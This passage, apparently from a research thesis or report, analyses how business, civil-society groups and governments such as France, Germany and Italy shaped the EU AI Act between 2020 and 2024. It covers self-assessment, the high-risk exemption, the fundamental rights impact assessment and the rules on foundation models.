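Every type of group supported mandatory requirements. Business support was well above the middle of the scale, but business still differed clearly from the rest. In the preprint of the article, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) report a gap between business and academic respondents of 0.47 points for concern and 0.36 for stringency, each with a standard error of 0.09. The type of group accounts for a little under a fifth of the variation in either score, so respondents of the same type also disagreed a good deal. On individual requirements, business and academics differed most on human oversight (0.55) and training data (0.46) and least on information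 about a system's purpose (0.23).

The researchers also expected a wider gap in countries with stronger AI industries, because companies there have more to gain from a common market with light rules and other groups have seen more of the technology's problems. They measured each country's commercial AI sector with an index from 0 to 10. From the bottom of the index to the top, a business respondent's predicted concern falls from about 4.1 to 3.8 and its predicted stringency score from 4.4 to 4.1, while other groups' scores rise slightly. Based on the preprint's rounded coefficients, the gap in concern grows from about 0.3 points to 0.9, and the gap in stringency from about 0.2 to 0.8. Tallberg and colleagues conclude that the data support both expectations, but only the result for concern is statistically significant at the 5% level. The stringency result is the same estimated size but just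 misses that threshold.

The main results held when the researchers analysed each question separately, left out organisations based in Belgium or added respondents from outside the EU. The published article also reports that technology companies were 0.4 points less concerned than other businesses, but this finding is less secure. The difference is significant only at the 10% level, and it has the opposite sign in the preprint's regression table.

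The study measures preferences and does not compare the answers with the draft, so it cannot show whether the Commission listened more to one side. The answers are also public statements by organisations that chose to take part, and a company may call human oversight important because calling it unimportant would look bad. General approval also commits an organisation to little. For example, the European Round Table for Industry's *Expert Paper Artificial Intelligence* (2021), published a month before the draft, "wholeheartedly supports" the White Paper's aim of building trust in AI and encouraging its use.

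The stringency score covers what the law should require but not who should check that a system complies, a gap that matters for the history of internal control. A company could give all six requirements the top rating and still want to assess its own compliance.

### Who asked for internal control

DigitalEurope, which also had a seat in the expert group, made the clearest request. In its comments of 12 June 2020 on the White Paper, it took the Commission's plan to mean that a designated body would test and certify high-risk systems (DigitalEurope, 2020). It preferred that companies set up internal governance, which a voluntary certificate for their processes could strengthen, with no new check before sale. If the Commission did add new assessments, it wrote, they should "be based on self-assessment" and apply only where there was a serious risk of significant harm to health and safety.

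Large companies made a similar case in private. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, describes meetings in which Google, Microsoft and Meta told the Commission that their corporate principles showed they could carry out "robust self-assessment" of high-risk systems. The report draws on documents that the campaign group obtained through freedom-of-information requests. It mostly covers the period after April 2021, but also cites earlier research showing that technology companies lobbied for self-assessment while the Commission was writing its draft.

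Tallberg and colleagues report that PICUM, a Brussels organisation for the rights of undocumented migrants, took the opposite view in the consultation and asked for evaluation by "a trusted external actor, and not on the basis of self-regulation".

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), published on 21 April, largely matched the companies' position. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider alone would carry out the assessment. It would verify that its quality management system met the law, check its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirm that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale matched that documentation. It would then sign a declaration of conformity and register the system in an EU database. In the eighth area, biometric identification,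 an outside body would have to assess the system unless the provider had fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. AI in regulated products would follow the procedure set by existing product law. The Commission could later extend outside assessment to the other seven areas by delegated act.

This case reaches level 3 on the four-level scale of evidence. DigitalEurope made a dated demand, the Commission received it ten months before the draft, and the draft matches it on this point. If DigitalEurope read the White Paper correctly, the Commission moved away from outside certification after the consultation, which also favours the lobbying explanation. The case lacks an internal note or an official's account that connects the change to what the companies said.

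### The product-safety precedent

The Commission may simply have reused its normal method, because the Act follows EU product safety law, under which many manufacturers already assess their own goods. DigitalEurope cited this system in 2020 as the reason AI assessments should work the same way. In its explanatory memorandum to the draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), the Commission also presented internal checks as part of the established product-law model.

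The precedent of product law explains more of the draft than lobbying does. The Commission also took harmonised standards, declarations of conformity and market surveillance authorities from that law. Officials who had used these tools for decades did not need a trade association to suggest them, and some would probably have proposed self-checking even if DigitalEurope had never written.

Product law left the Commission a choice of procedures, from a manufacturer's own declaration to a full outside examination. Legislators tend to choose stricter procedures for more dangerous goods, but the Commission chose the lightest one for most Annex III systems, even though it called them high-risk. In the memorandum, it explained that regulation of AI was at an early stage, the sector was very innovative, and expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to build up.

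CompTIA, an American technology trade association, had made a similar argument about capacity in the consultation, warning of "a significant backlog" at newly established testing centres (quoted in Lake, 2026, *What Survives Legalisation?*). The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because anyone who asked how many people could audit a machine-learning system in 2020 would have seen the problem. The expert group had also made self-checking familiar by publishing a list in July 2020 that companies could use to "self-assess" against its ethics guidelines (Agence Europe, *Publication of final assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*). That list was voluntary, whereas a provider that used internal control would be legally responsible for the result.

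Precedent therefore explains why self-checking was the obvious option. Lobbying may have made officials more confident in choosing it for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, where the danger is unfair treatment more than physical injury and where product-safety law had rarely been applied. The available evidence does not show how much difference lobbying made.

### Whether legal drafting filters demands

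Lake's master's thesis at Leiden University offers another explanation for the gap between what groups asked for and what became law. A regulation has to specify who must do what and which authority will enforce it. Requests already in this form can go into a legal text, but broad ethical principles and calls for innovation cannot, whoever makes them. A law full of procedures and oversight bodies may therefore reflect the needs of legal drafting rather than capture by the groups that asked for them.

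To test the idea, Lake took 326 of the 440 position papers from the 2020 consultation, leaving out those that were too short or not in English. A program searched each sentence for keywords and assigned it to a theme such as fundamental rights, innovation or certification. Lake then sorted the papers into six clusters by their mix of themes, and measured how closely each cluster's mix resembled that of the White Paper and that of the final Act. Companies and business associations made up about 70% of the industry-oriented cluster. This cluster and the one focused on innovation had the largest drops in similarity from the White Paper to the Act. The cluster focused on technical governance had the smallest drop, and the rights-oriented cluster was in between.

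Lake concludes that the industry cluster's loss is evidence against the idea that well-resourced groups simply got their way, but the method is too coarse to support that. It records the subjects a paper discusses and not the positions it takes, so papers for and against self-assessment can look alike. One group of keywords includes "regulation" and "regulatory", and the Act refers to itself as "this Regulation" throughout, which must account for part of the large growth Lake finds in the governance theme. The thesis also gives inconsistent figures for how much text the program classified. The main text gives an average of about 9% of sentences, while the appendix gives roughly half in a typical document.

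Lake's thesis compares the White Paper of 2020 with the Act of 2024 and skips the draft of April 2021, so it cannot separate the effects of the Commission's drafting from those of three years of negotiation. Lake does write, however, that the pattern was already present in the 2021 draft. Lake acknowledges not having observed how decisions were made and says that establishing a cause would require interviews and process tracing. The thesis also cites Tallberg and colleagues as showing what drives influence in the EU, but their study examined preferences and did not try to explain influence.

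The general argument is still plausible, and the best evidence for it comes from outside the thesis. The Commission's stated reason for leaving environmental and social well-being out of the draft is the one Lake's theory predicts. The return of the red lines fits too, since a ban is easy to write into law. But the filter cannot explain the choice of internal control, because "the provider shall assess" is as easy to draft as "an independent body shall assess", and both rules are enforceable. Filtering may also help organised business, since companies with regulatory lawyers can put their demands into usable legal language more easily than a small charity can. Lake makes a related point in recommending that the Commission help consultation participants phrase their concerns in workable terms.

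### What industry did not get

DigitalEurope preferred internal governance without a prescribed list of requirements, but the Commission rejected it. The Commission's draft imposed binding duties on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, with fines for companies that broke them. It left only AI outside the regulated categories to voluntary codes of conduct. DigitalEurope did obtain self-assessment, which was its fallback.

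DigitalEurope also failed to narrow the law's scope. It had asked the Commission to remove "immaterial damages" from the definition of risk and to rely on existing sector laws instead of building a separate system for AI. The Commission proposed a single law across sectors and counted harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, which is why recruitment, education and credit scoring appeared in Annex III. In July 2020 DigitalEurope had summarised the expert group's last report as finding that Europeans "are well protected from potential harm or discrimination", but nine months later the Commission proposed a law on the assumption that they were not.

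On some other points, the draft matched what industry wanted. The Commission dropped the voluntary label, which DigitalEurope had called premature. It also replaced the White Paper's broad test of sector and use with a list of specific uses, which was close to DigitalEurope's request for a clear and possibly exhaustive list. CCIA Europe had warned that strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for AI would have "a chilling effect on innovation", and the draft contained no liability rules. But the Commission was handling liability in a separate initiative, so the omission does not show that it had accepted CCIA Europe's argument.

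Schyns recounts that over a hundred non-governmental organisations thought the bans and the high-risk duties did not go far enough. Companies now had a text with numbered articles that they could seek to amend. The draft did not yet include the high-risk exemption or separate rules for general-purpose AI.

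## April 2021 to June 2023: amendments in the Council and the Parliament

After April 2021 the Council and the Parliament amended the Commission's draft separately. In the Council, government officials worked through the draft under the Portuguese, Slovenian, French and Czech presidencies, and ministers adopted a common position on 6 December 2022. In the Parliament, the rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. MEPs adopted their position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. These texts were the two institutions' opening positions for the trilogue negotiations on the final law.

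Industry lobbied hard on three provisions. The table gives their key wording in the Commission's draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) and the European Parliament's amendments. "Deployers" are organisations that use an AI system in their work.

| Provision | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
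|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | No rules | High-risk requirements, but only "as from the date of application of the implementing acts" | Separate duties for providers of "foundation models" |
| Systems in an Annex III area | "shall also be considered high-risk" | High-risk "unless the output of the system is purely accessory" to a decision | High-risk "if they pose a significant risk of harm" |
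| Fundamental rights impact assessment | None | None | "deployers shall conduct an assessment of the systems' impact" |

### General-purpose AI in the Council

The Commission's draft tied duties to a system's intended use, so it did not cover a system without one particular use. Council minutes that Schyns obtained for Corporate Europe Observatory show that the Commission saw no need to define general-purpose AI, "as only high-risk use is regulated". Article 52a of an early Council draft made the exclusion explicit, providing that selling or using a general-purpose system would not "by themselves only" bring it under the Act. A company that used the system for a high-risk purpose would count as the provider and carry the duties.

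The French presidency reversed this in May 2022. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022) deleted Article 52a and required general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems" to meet the rules on risk management, data, documentation, user information and accuracy. It allowed providers to use internal control, and it exempted small and medium-sized firms and any provider that had in good faith ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions. According to the minutes of a meeting on 17 May, some governments welcomed the change and others wanted general-purpose AI to "not be covered by the regulation".

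Companies objected within weeks. Google told the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden to GPAI providers", and wrote in a July 2022 paper that some of the requirements "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft wrote in an open letter to the Czech presidency, which had taken over that month, that it saw "no need for the AI Act to have a specific section" on GPAI. In September, BSA, a software trade association that Microsoft created in 1988, circulated a letter urging the EU institutions to reject the proposals. BusinessEurope and DigitalEurope made similar arguments. The US government also warned the Czech presidency in a "non-paper", an unofficial position document, that duties on every provider would be "very burdensome, technically difficult, and in some cases impossible".

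Small firms' representatives disagreed about whether to sign BSA's letter. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who heads the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some firms in the Alliance's network to sign it. The Alliance advised them not to, because it saw no benefit for small companies. Allied for Startups signed, and said that many European start-ups would themselves have to comply with the new duties.

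The Council's final text went further than France's by applying all the high-risk requirements to these systems, including logging and human oversight. But the requirements would not take effect until the Commission had adapted them to general-purpose AI through implementing acts, which it would have to adopt within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. A provider could still avoid the requirements by excluding all high-risk uses, unless it had good reason to expect misuse.

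Schyns counts the delay as a win for the large technology companies, but the associations' own papers support a more limited claim. In its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022), written eight days after ministers adopted the text, Bitkom opposed including general-purpose AI at all. It also rejected the use of implementing acts, arguing that such a central question should not be left to "the EU's administrative body". In case the Council's approach survived, Bitkom proposed line-by-line changes. Under these, a provider would have to exclude only "reasonably foreseeable" high-risk uses to be exempt, and would lose the exemption only if it promoted its system for those uses.

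The outcome was therefore worse for industry than the Commission's draft, which had no rules for these systems, but better than the French draft, because industry gained time and another chance to argue about the details.

The evidence that lobbying caused the delay reaches level 3. Microsoft's letter and the American paper went to the presidency while it was still drafting the text. According to the Council of the EU (2022), the presidency revised the main article on general-purpose AI for a meeting on 29 September 2022, in order to tailor the requirements. But the Council gave its own reason for using implementing acts, which was that governments would "keep the final say" on how the requirements applied, and governments often want that regardless of what companies tell them.

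More evidence is hard to get because Council diplomats do not have to declare meetings with lobbyists, and the French and Czech delegations did not answer Schyns's request for comment. In *Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act*, Padeiro (2024) set out to study the five largest American technology companies at this stage and interviewed people working in the Council. But the thesis "assumes the existence and influence of lobbying", so it is a poor test of that influence.

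### How the high-risk exemption works

Under the Commission's draft, a system was high-risk if its intended use appeared in Annex III. Companies complained that this would cover many harmless tools. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that systems that draft job descriptions, or exam questions for a teacher to select from, should not be high-risk merely because recruitment and education are listed areas. The objection is reasonable, because a company selling such a tool would otherwise have to meet all the high-risk requirements even though the tool makes no decisions about people.

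The Council and the Parliament both responded by adding a test of the system's actual effect. In the Council's version, the provider judged whether the output was "purely accessory" to the decision and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk. If it was, the high-risk requirements did not apply, and Article 6 did not require the provider to notify anyone. The Commission would specify within a year what counted as purely accessory.

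The Parliament's version based classification directly on significant risk and added a check. A provider that believed its system posed no such risk would have to send the national authority a reasoned notification, and the authority would have three months to object. The provider could sell the system in the meantime but would risk a fine if it had classified the system wrongly. Authorities would also report each year how many notifications they had received and what they had decided.

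The Act of 2024 combined parts of both. A provider now goes through these steps:

1. It checks whether the system's intended use falls in an Annex III area.
2. It checks whether the system profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them. If it does, the system is always high-risk.
3. It asks whether the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past human decisions without replacing human review, or prepares for an assessment that someone else makes.
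4. If one of these applies and the system poses no significant risk, the provider documents its reasoning and registers the system before selling it.

A tool that puts CVs into a common format would probably qualify for the exemption, but one that scores applicants would fail at the second step. Providers don't need an authority's approval before using the exemption, although authorities can ask for the documentation, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Outsiders learn that a provider has used the exemption mainly through the registration duty. Access Now's *A call to EU legislators* later opposed the Commission's plan to abolish that duty.

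The rule on profiling was a defeat for some companies. During the trilogue, DOT Europe (2023) had asked that profiling count as high-risk only where it has "significant legal effects on the individual".

### Why critics call it a loophole

On 7 September 2023, BEUC, EDRi, Access Now and 115 other organisations called on lawmakers to restore the Commission's original rule, according to BEUC's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023). Their main objection, set out in Access Now's *Joint statement*, was that the company subject to the law would decide whether the law applied to it. They expected countries to interpret the test differently, authorities to lack the staff to check companies' judgments, and careful developers to lose business to unscrupulous ones. They said companies would decide "unilaterally", which fits the Council's text better than the Parliament's, though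 a footnote to the statement acknowledges the three-month review.

Estonia made the most detailed criticism in its comments of 4 October 2022, which appear in the Council of the EU's *Member State comments on first part of third compromise proposal on AIA*. It pointed out that systems which only advise a human decision-maker had caused some of the worst fundamental rights problems so far, and it doubted that a provider could know in advance how much weight its customers would give to the output. A provider could avoid its duties by writing into its contracts that customers must use the system only in an accessory way, even if customers ignored the clause.

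This criticism is strong because the Council acknowledged its premise in its own text. The article on human oversight requires that people who supervise high-risk systems be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. If people defer to a system's advice, the system can determine a decision while formally only assisting with it.

Estonia supported clarifying the limits of Annex III, but it objected to the ambiguity of "purely accessory" and would have preferred an explicit list of exempt uses. It gave the example of a grammar checker that a university uses while writing admission letters. In its view, Annex III already excluded this tool because it does not determine who gets in. Lawmakers could list the exempt uses if every harmless tool were as easy to identify as this one. OpenAI's exam example is harder to classify, because a bad question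 can affect a pupil's result even after a teacher has approved it.

### Where the exemption came from

BEUC calls the loophole "the result of corporate lobbying". The evidence for this is mostly that the text changed after companies lobbied and resembles what they asked for. Perrigo reports that lawmakers added an exemption after OpenAI sent its paper, and quotes Daniel Leufer of Access Now, who said it "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

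But the idea was older than OpenAI's paper. Biometric Update's *Czech presidency hopes to shape AI Act* describes a draft in which a system would be high-risk only if it took effect without human review or was more than an accessory to a human decision. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council* reports that the presidency planned to present that draft to governments on 20 July 2022, about two months before OpenAI sent its paper. The presidency had prepared the draft after governments debated a policy options paper on 5 July. Three OpenAI employees had met Commission officials in June and expressed concern that more systems would count as high-risk by default. However, an official who knew about the meeting told Perrigo that "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like". OpenAI may have strengthened support for the exemption, but it probably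 did not invent the idea.

The available evidence of influence on this clause is stronger for Estonia, which was trying to narrow the exemption, than for any company. Estonia asked the presidency to rewrite the clause as a limited exception, so that listed systems would be high-risk "unless" the condition applied, and to have the Commission specify "the circumstances where the output" would be purely accessory. The Council's final text has the same structure, and its passage on what the Commission must specify matches Estonia's suggestion almost word for word. According to the Council of the EU, the presidency used governments' written comments to prepare its next draft. Other governments may have suggested the same changes, and Estonia did not get the explicit list of exempt uses it preferred, though the four conditions in the 2024 Act come closer to one.

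Trade associations wanted a narrower high-risk category. Fourteen industry organisations, including the carmakers' association ACEA, the retail association EuroCommerce and BSA, sent the Parliament a joint paper as it was finalising its compromise text. Mangin's *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament* summarises their demands, which were to keep the risk-based approach and define "high-risk" to match it, allocate responsibilities properly along the value chain, and avoid overlap with other laws. The Parliament's test of significant risk fits the first demand, but the demand as summarised is so general that many other tests would fit it too. The paper therefore adds little evidence that its signatories shaped this clause, even though the outcome suited them.

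### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The Parliament acted against industry's wishes on the rights assessment. The Commission's draft put most duties on the provider, who may know little about the people a system affects. MEPs wanted the deployer to examine the system's effects on those people before using it. Under their text, an employer that bought a recruitment tool would have to describe its planned use, identify which groups it might affect, assess the foreseeable effects on their rights and plan how to reduce any harm. If the employer could not produce such a plan, it would have to refrain from using the tool and inform the authorities.

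Deployers other than small and medium-sized firms also had to notify the national authority and give bodies such as equality agencies and trade unions six weeks to comment. The duty covered every Annex III area except critical infrastructure.

Bitkom (2023) and its French counterpart Numeum objected to the assessment in March, three months before the vote. They argued that the provider's duties on risk management and data governance already covered harm to fundamental rights, and that users already had to act when they noticed a risk. DigitalEurope (2023) later called the assessment "merely duplicative" and wanted the trilogue negotiators to reject it.

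The objection is only partly right. A provider can test whether its software treats men and women differently, but it can't know how a particular employer will set the cut-off score or whether rejected applicants will be able to complain. An assessment in "the specific context of use" would examine both. Some duplication was possible, so the Parliament's text let deployers reuse earlier assessments, including those of providers, and required them to combine this assessment with any data protection assessment they already had to make.

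Industry did not get the fundamental rights impact assessment removed, but the final duty was much narrower than the one MEPs had adopted. Agence Europe's *Under 'AI Act', Council of the EU could accept European Parliament's request* reports that in July 2023 the Spanish presidency asked governments whether they could be flexible on the assessment. The 2024 Act applies it to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Most private employers that use an AI recruitment tool are exempt. The narrowing partly matches what DigitalEurope wanted, but governments had their own reasons to limit a duty they had never proposed.

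### Foundation models in the Parliament

MEPs disagreed about general-purpose AI from the start. In amendments tabled in 2022, the Greens and the Left proposed treating any system with "undetermined or indeterminate" uses as high-risk. The liberal Renew group wanted the original developers to meet only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, while the centre-right European People's Party accepted a somewhat longer list of rules. The conservative ECR group proposed that general-purpose systems should not "by themselves only" fall under the Act.

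ECR's phrase is identical to the one in the Council's deleted Article 52a. Svenja Hahn and other Renew members wrote that their amendment followed a Council proposal. These amendments also closely match companies' position papers, so a researcher who compared only those documents might credit the companies, although at least part of the text came from the Council. Companies could still have influenced the Council's draft before MEPs borrowed from it.

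Companies had access to the Parliament. Schyns counted 1,012 meetings on AI that MEPs had recorded by mid-January 2023, with 551 different lobbyists. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56% of them. Google had the most meetings, with 28, followed by BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14. The true number of meetings is higher, because most MEPs did not have to report theirs and the reporting rules did not cover their assistants, who do much of the drafting. One assistant told Schyns that good lobbyists therefore prefer to meet the assistants. Nobody knows whether including the unreported meetings would change the balance between business and other lobbyists.

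Schyns's report appeared in February 2023, when the Parliament's negotiators had postponed the question of general-purpose AI. Schyns judged strict obligations for such systems "highly unlikely" to come out of the final negotiations. Four months later the Parliament voted for a separate set of duties on the providers of foundation models, its name for powerful systems trained on large quantities of data. As Perrigo summarises them, providers would have to carry out risk assessments, prevent their models from generating illegal content and disclose whether they had trained them on copyrighted material.

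Google, Microsoft and BSA had asked the EU not to impose such duties, so this was a defeat for them. But MEPs had also dropped the idea that general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk, which OpenAI had feared most. OpenAI's spokesperson told Perrigo that the company supported treating foundation models as a separate category. DigitalEurope's *'A text we can work with'* (2023) welcomed the more precise scope and called the vote a good basis for further discussion.

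Perrigo's strongest example of influence concerns another clause, an amendment that would have made generative AI high-risk if its output could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". In its paper, OpenAI objected to the amendment and recommended relying on labelling duties instead. The Parliament's June text did not contain the amendment, and Sarah Chander of EDRi concluded, "They got what they asked for."

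The records published with the article show that OpenAI sent its paper to the Commission and the Council, but not that the paper reached an MEP. Schyns reports that in early 2023, months after OpenAI had sent it, the Parliament was still moving towards labelling generative systems as high-risk. MEPs may have dropped the plan because of OpenAI's arguments, or because the new foundation-model duties made it unnecessary. The evidence is at level 2 (a demand and a matching text).

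### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes officials, MEPs and diplomats scrambling to keep up with it in the middle of the negotiations. ChatGPT came too late to affect the Council's text, because government representatives had agreed on the final wording on 18 November and ministers adopted it unchanged. General-purpose AI was already on the agenda, since the French proposal to regulate it was half a year old by then.

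The timing fits better in the Parliament. Before ChatGPT's release, MEPs were divided over how much to ask of the original developers, and in early 2023 they set the question aside. By June a large majority supported specific duties. ChatGPT made it hard to maintain that only the companies adapting a model needed rules, because its developer was offering it directly to the public for almost any purpose. Rossi describes a similar change during the making of the GDPR, when the Snowden revelations weakened companies' position. However, no MEP's account or internal note confirms that ChatGPT caused the change, and the main evidence is the sequence of events.

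Public attention does not explain the other two provisions well. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*, Benifei's social democrats and several other groups were already calling for a rights assessment on 30 June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. The high-risk exemption passed in the same vote as the duties on foundation models, when AI was constantly in the news, but most of the coverage was about chatbots. Few people were following the classification rule in Article 6, and the 118 organisations published their joint statement only after both institutions had adopted a version of the exemption.

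Companies kept up their lobbying despite the new attention. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* puts the corporate share of MEPs' meetings on AI at 66% in 2023, up from 56% in 2019–2022. Industry lost on foundation models while its share of meetings was rising. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, then withdrew the warning.

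Associations also adapted their demands to the Council's and the Parliament's texts. *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023), a paper setting out German industry's recommendations for the trilogue, assumed that only points already raised by one of the institutions had a chance of being adopted. CCIA Europe (2023) praised the Commission's original focus on high-risk uses, but it preferred the Council's treatment of general-purpose AI to the Parliament's, though it still considered the Council's too broad. By then, according to Social Europe, the large technology companies had shifted their attention from the Parliament to the Commission and the national governments.

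## June 2023 to August 2024: the bargain over general-purpose models

When the trilogue on the AI Act began in June 2023, the Parliament wanted safety duties for every provider of a foundation model. The provisional deal reached on 9 December gave most providers only documentation and copyright duties and kept the safety duties for the most capable models. In those six months, American developers, European start-ups and the governments of France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken the Parliament's text, but they disagreed about what should replace it.

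### The open letter

Two weeks after the Parliament's vote, about 150 European business leaders published an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence*, which Fortune (2023) reported on 30 June. The signatories included the heads of Siemens, Renault and Deutsche Telekom, the three founders of the French developer Mistral AI, and leaders of associations such as France Digitale and the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband). They objected that the Parliament would heavily regulate foundation models "regardless of their use cases", and predicted that innovative companies would move abroad and investors would withdraw.

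Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) names three initiators: Airbus chairman René Obermann, venture investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, and Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs. O was also a co-founding adviser of Mistral but signed only under his old government title.

The signatories wrote that lawmakers must enforce a duty of care in developing models, labels on AI-generated content and "safety testing prior to the introduction of new models". But they wanted the law to state only broad principles, and an EU body of experts to work out the details in dialogue with business and revise them as the technology changed.

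The final Act similarly sets out short duties and leaves the detail to a code of practice, though its duties are firmer than the signatories wanted. This is level 2 evidence on the four-level scale (a demand and a matching text). EU product law had long left technical detail to documents outside the legislation, so the negotiators did not need the letter to think of this approach.

### How the models came to be split into two tiers

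Large American companies lobbied national governments during the trilogue, and Corporate Europe Observatory obtained some of their papers through a freedom-of-information request to the Swedish government. In early September, Google wrote that the law should cover "only the most capable foundation models when they are deployed for high-risk uses". Microsoft welcomed the Parliament's approach as more targeted than the Council's, but wanted to delete the references to independent experts and to exempt models that a company had not put on the market. In August, the US government suggested, among other things, that experts checking foundation models need only be "sufficiently" independent.

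In October the negotiators considered a separate tier for "very capable foundation models". Providers in this tier would have faced regular external vetting and independent audits, and would have been required to have a strategy for reducing risks. The think tank The Future Society estimated that about ten providers would fall into this tier.

The plan leaked on 17 October. Microsoft had already sent governments an updated paper, dated 13 October, asking them to regulate only the most capable category of models. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. It may have, but Google's September paper had also singled out the most capable models, so the idea was already circulating. A few days after the leak, Google asked the negotiators to reject the new tier, comparing the plan to regulating the details of how a car is built instead of crash-testing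 it.

*The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, traces the negotiation from draft to draft. Wang finds that by this stage most of the American companies, with Google as the main exception, had stopped opposing model rules and were arguing about which models the rules should cover. In its October paper, Microsoft proposed using the amount of computation to separate ordinary models from advanced ones.

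### The paper by France, Germany and Italy

ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* notes that the trilogue had already agreed on a tiered approach when the three governments turned against it. According to Wang, their officials told a Council working group on 9 November that they opposed any binding rules for foundation models. In response, the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

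The governments of Italy, France and Germany then put their position in writing in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They called their plan "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", and it would have worked as follows:

1. Each developer publishes a model card, a standard description of the model. It might give the number of parameters, the intended uses and limits, the results of studies on bias, and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model fail).
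2. An AI governance body helps to develop guidelines and can check how developers apply the cards.
3. Companies report suspected breaches of the code to this body, and the authority makes them public.
4. No sanctions apply at first. If developers repeatedly leave breaches uncorrected during an observation period, the EU can set up sanctions after studying the problem.

The model card was the only mandatory element. The governments also said they were "opposed to a two-tier approach for foundation models", which put them at odds with Microsoft as well as the Parliament.

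The governments reasoned that risks lie in the use of AI and not in the technology. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, said, "We need to regulate the applications and not the technology" (quoted in The Decoder). This argument is fair for harms that depend on context, but weaker for defects in a model that pass into every product built on it. The model card the governments themselves proposed would have reported bias and security tests, which a developer runs on the model before anyone has chosen an application.

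Wang finds that the joint paper from Germany, France and Italy deepened the deadlock in the talks, though Reuters had expected it to speed them up (*Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, Inquirer Technology, 2023). Euractiv (2023) pointed out that these were the EU's three biggest countries, and the talks had about three weeks left.

### Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha

Campaigners attribute the three governments' position largely to two start-ups. Former Google and Meta employees founded Mistral in April 2023 and raised €105 million within four weeks. Just over two months after its founding, the company's representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for the Act. Representatives of Mistral and Dust, another French start-up, also had dinner with President Macron at the Élysée Palace.

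Dust's co-founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote in a post quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory that France's leadership had announced something based on a point he had made a week earlier, which had never happened to him before. Such first-hand testimony is rare, but Polu posted it on 15 June, five months before the three-government paper, and he did not identify the announcement. His post is therefore better evidence of access than of influence over the AI Act.

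Cédric O gave Mistral its best connections. He and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, sat on the French government's committee on generative AI, alongside Google and Meta. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that France's transparency authority had forbidden O to lobby his former government colleagues, and that French senators criticised his conflict of interest. In 2022, as secretary of state, O had said that "we need more regulation" and that he would accept different rules in Europe and the United States. By October 2023 he was warning that the Act could kill Mistral. His new job is an obvious explanation for the change, but Mistral did not exist in 2022, and a minister who had stayed in office might also have changed course to protect it.

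The German record is more detailed. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). The officials included Chancellor Olaf Scholz, the economics minister Robert Habeck, and Wissing. The company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, also attended the cabinet's retreat in August. LobbyControl obtained papers in which Aleph Alpha argued to the government that the law should regulate applications, not models. Wang, citing LobbyControl, adds that ministers discussed the company's objections one by one.

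For Germany's negotiating position, this is level 3 evidence, because the demand reached people who could act on it in time. But many others had made the same argument to the same governments. Microsoft had told the Commission in March to regulate "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". CCIA Europe and 14 other associations asked the negotiators to focus on high-risk applications instead of the underlying technology, DigitalEurope (2023) wanted technology-neutral risk categories, and German industry's *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* also recommended regulating uses. Wissing's sentence matches all of these papers. The start-ups mainly added an example of a European company that the rules might hurt.

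Both start-ups accepted the result. Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis credited "significant improvements on the finish line".

In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi had reported that the large companies lobbied less towards the end of the talks because Mistral was doing it for them. The suspicion rests on timing, and Mistral had enough reason of its own to want light rules.

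### The December deal and the compute threshold

On 20 November the Commission tried to save the tiered approach with a new compromise. According to Wang, it adopted the three governments' idea of model cards and set the upper tier at 10^26 training operations. The US executive order on AI of 30 October had used the same number for its reporting duties. Microsoft had proposed a compute threshold to governments a month before the Commission did, so I rate its influence on the choice of method at level 3, but the number more likely came from the US order.

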